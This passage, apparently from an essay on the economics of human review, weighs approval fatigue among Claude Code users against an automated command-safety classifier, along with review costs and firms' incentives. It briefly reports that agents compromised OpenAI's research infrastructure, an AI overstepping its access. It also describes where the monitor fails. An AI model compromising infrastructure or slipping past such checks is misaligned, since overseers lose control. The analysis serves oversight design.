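Frequent requests for permission make this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Like Marta's 98 per cent, that figure alone doesn't show that people reviewed carelessly, since most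 of the commands were probably harmless.

A test with planted commands is more revealing. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, an outside firm observed 1,053 paid testers, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, according to Hyrax, a software website. An automated classifier, which judges whether a command is safe to run, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

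The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers with long sessions may differ from the others. But fatigue can't be the main reason they missed dangerous commands, because they missed five in six even when fresh. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared, since paid testers have less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk.

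Anthropic also benefits if people accept fewer interruptions, and the 89 per cent figure does not count the harmless commands that the classifier blocks. Still, these doubts do not account for so large a gap. If the testers' misses were unrelated to the classifier's, using both would have stopped about 90.5 per cent, 1.5 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

The cost model used a fixed catch rate, but these results suggest that the rate can fall as reviews pile up. Suppose one agent action in a million causes a loss of $10 million, so the expected loss per action is $10. A two-minute check by someone paid $85 an hour costs $2.83. The check saves an average of $8 if the catch rate is 80 per cent, but only 50 cents if it is 5 per cent. Adding review requests as a precaution can therefore lower the catch rate so far that each check costs more than it saves.

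Hyrax notes that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, and suggests that developers read plans carefully but click through commands by reflex. Some of those rejections may only mean that the developer had a better idea, but they do show that people exercise their judgement when a decision is large enough to be worth a few minutes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend reserving people's attention for actions that need judgement, letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before anyone reviews it, and leaving the other checks to machines. They also propose breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts for long jobs. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test whether these measures work.

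### Why a firm might buy too little

Even a bank that would profit from more review may not buy it, because the costs are easier to see than the benefits. The accounts show the €3,200 a day in salaries but not the €4,000 in losses that review prevented. If a year passes without a scandal, a finance director can't tell whether the reviewers prevented one or the software would have worked well enough without them. The bank could estimate the savings with seeded errors, but it would have to spend more on review before anyone had shown that review saves money.

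Output targets make the comparison worse. At 12 minutes a file, Marta gets through 40 in a day. Jonas, at 15 seconds, could get through 1,920. A manager who counts files will think Jonas is 48 times as productive, and may ask Marta to work more like him. Software firms face the same temptation to count output. Anthropic says that auto mode's users on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes, but that figure doesn't measure whether the changes are good, and it may partly reflect keen users switching the mode on first. Mitchell and colleagues want firms to remove targets that reward volume and to reward good oversight instead. But they warn that tracking how reviewers work is a form of surveillance, and that people will learn to satisfy whatever measure the firm picks.

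Training is a risky investment because the trained person can leave. Suppose a bank spends €30,000 to train a reviewer who then saves it €12,000 a year more than she costs. The bank gains €30,000 if she stays five years, but loses €6,000 if she leaves after two. Her next employer then gets a trained reviewer without paying for the training, so each bank would prefer that the others do it. Higher pay can encourage her to stay, and a contract can require her to repay the cost if she leaves, but a bank that expects trained reviewers to leave may still choose not to train any.

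Naming a reviewer can also reduce what a mistake costs the firm. If the bank can avoid part of the loss from a missed error by blaming Marta, its own *L* might fall from €500 to €300, which would raise its break-even error rate from 2 to 3.3 per cent. The bank would then pay for fewer careful reviews while still having someone sign every file.

These reasons suggest that organisations buy too little review, but nobody appears to have tested this by comparing what firms spend on review with what it would be worth to them. Some firms probably spend too much on cursory review. A firm that asks developers to approve hundreds of commands, or has a clerk sign every loan because the law requires a human, may be getting little judgement for its money. Cutting those approvals could free money and attention for reviews that catch problems.

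### The case for automated checks

Automated checks have few of these problems. They can cover every case, with no fatigue or staff turnover. Suppose a second program checks each loan for 5 cents and catches 60 per cent of the software's errors. By the cost model, it pays for itself as long as the software makes at least one error in 6,000 files. It also cuts the error rate from 2.5 per cent to 1 per cent, below the 2 per cent at which human review of every file breaks even. A cheap check can therefore make it uneconomic for Marta to review every file, even if it catches fewer errors than she does.

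Anthropic's staff have largely made this choice for themselves. According to Willison, members of the Claude Code team said that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, and that it handles the main risks far better than the average human reviewer. The evidence supports the second claim when the task is spotting dangerous commands one at a time.

Whether it holds elsewhere depends on which errors get through. The classifier let through about 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. A person would probably have missed them too if they were the hardest to recognise. But if the classifier missed them because it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, someone who thinks differently might have caught them easily. The average catch rates don't show which explanation is right. To find out, a firm would have to test people on the commands the classifier missed.

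People also have to decide what the checks are for. A classifier can block dangerous commands only after someone has decided what counts as dangerous and how many false alarms are tolerable. The bank's program can't determine whether *L* should include the €1,500 that a customer loses, because that depends on what the bank owes its customers. When an automated check keeps blocking an agent's actions, someone has to work out whether the agent or the check is at fault. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

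People can also take the largest decisions slowly, because there are few of them. OpenAI's September report says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. In Utah, the acne pilot can't advance without the state's written approval, however often the physicians agree with the AI. Officials have to give that approval only twice, so they can spend weeks on it.
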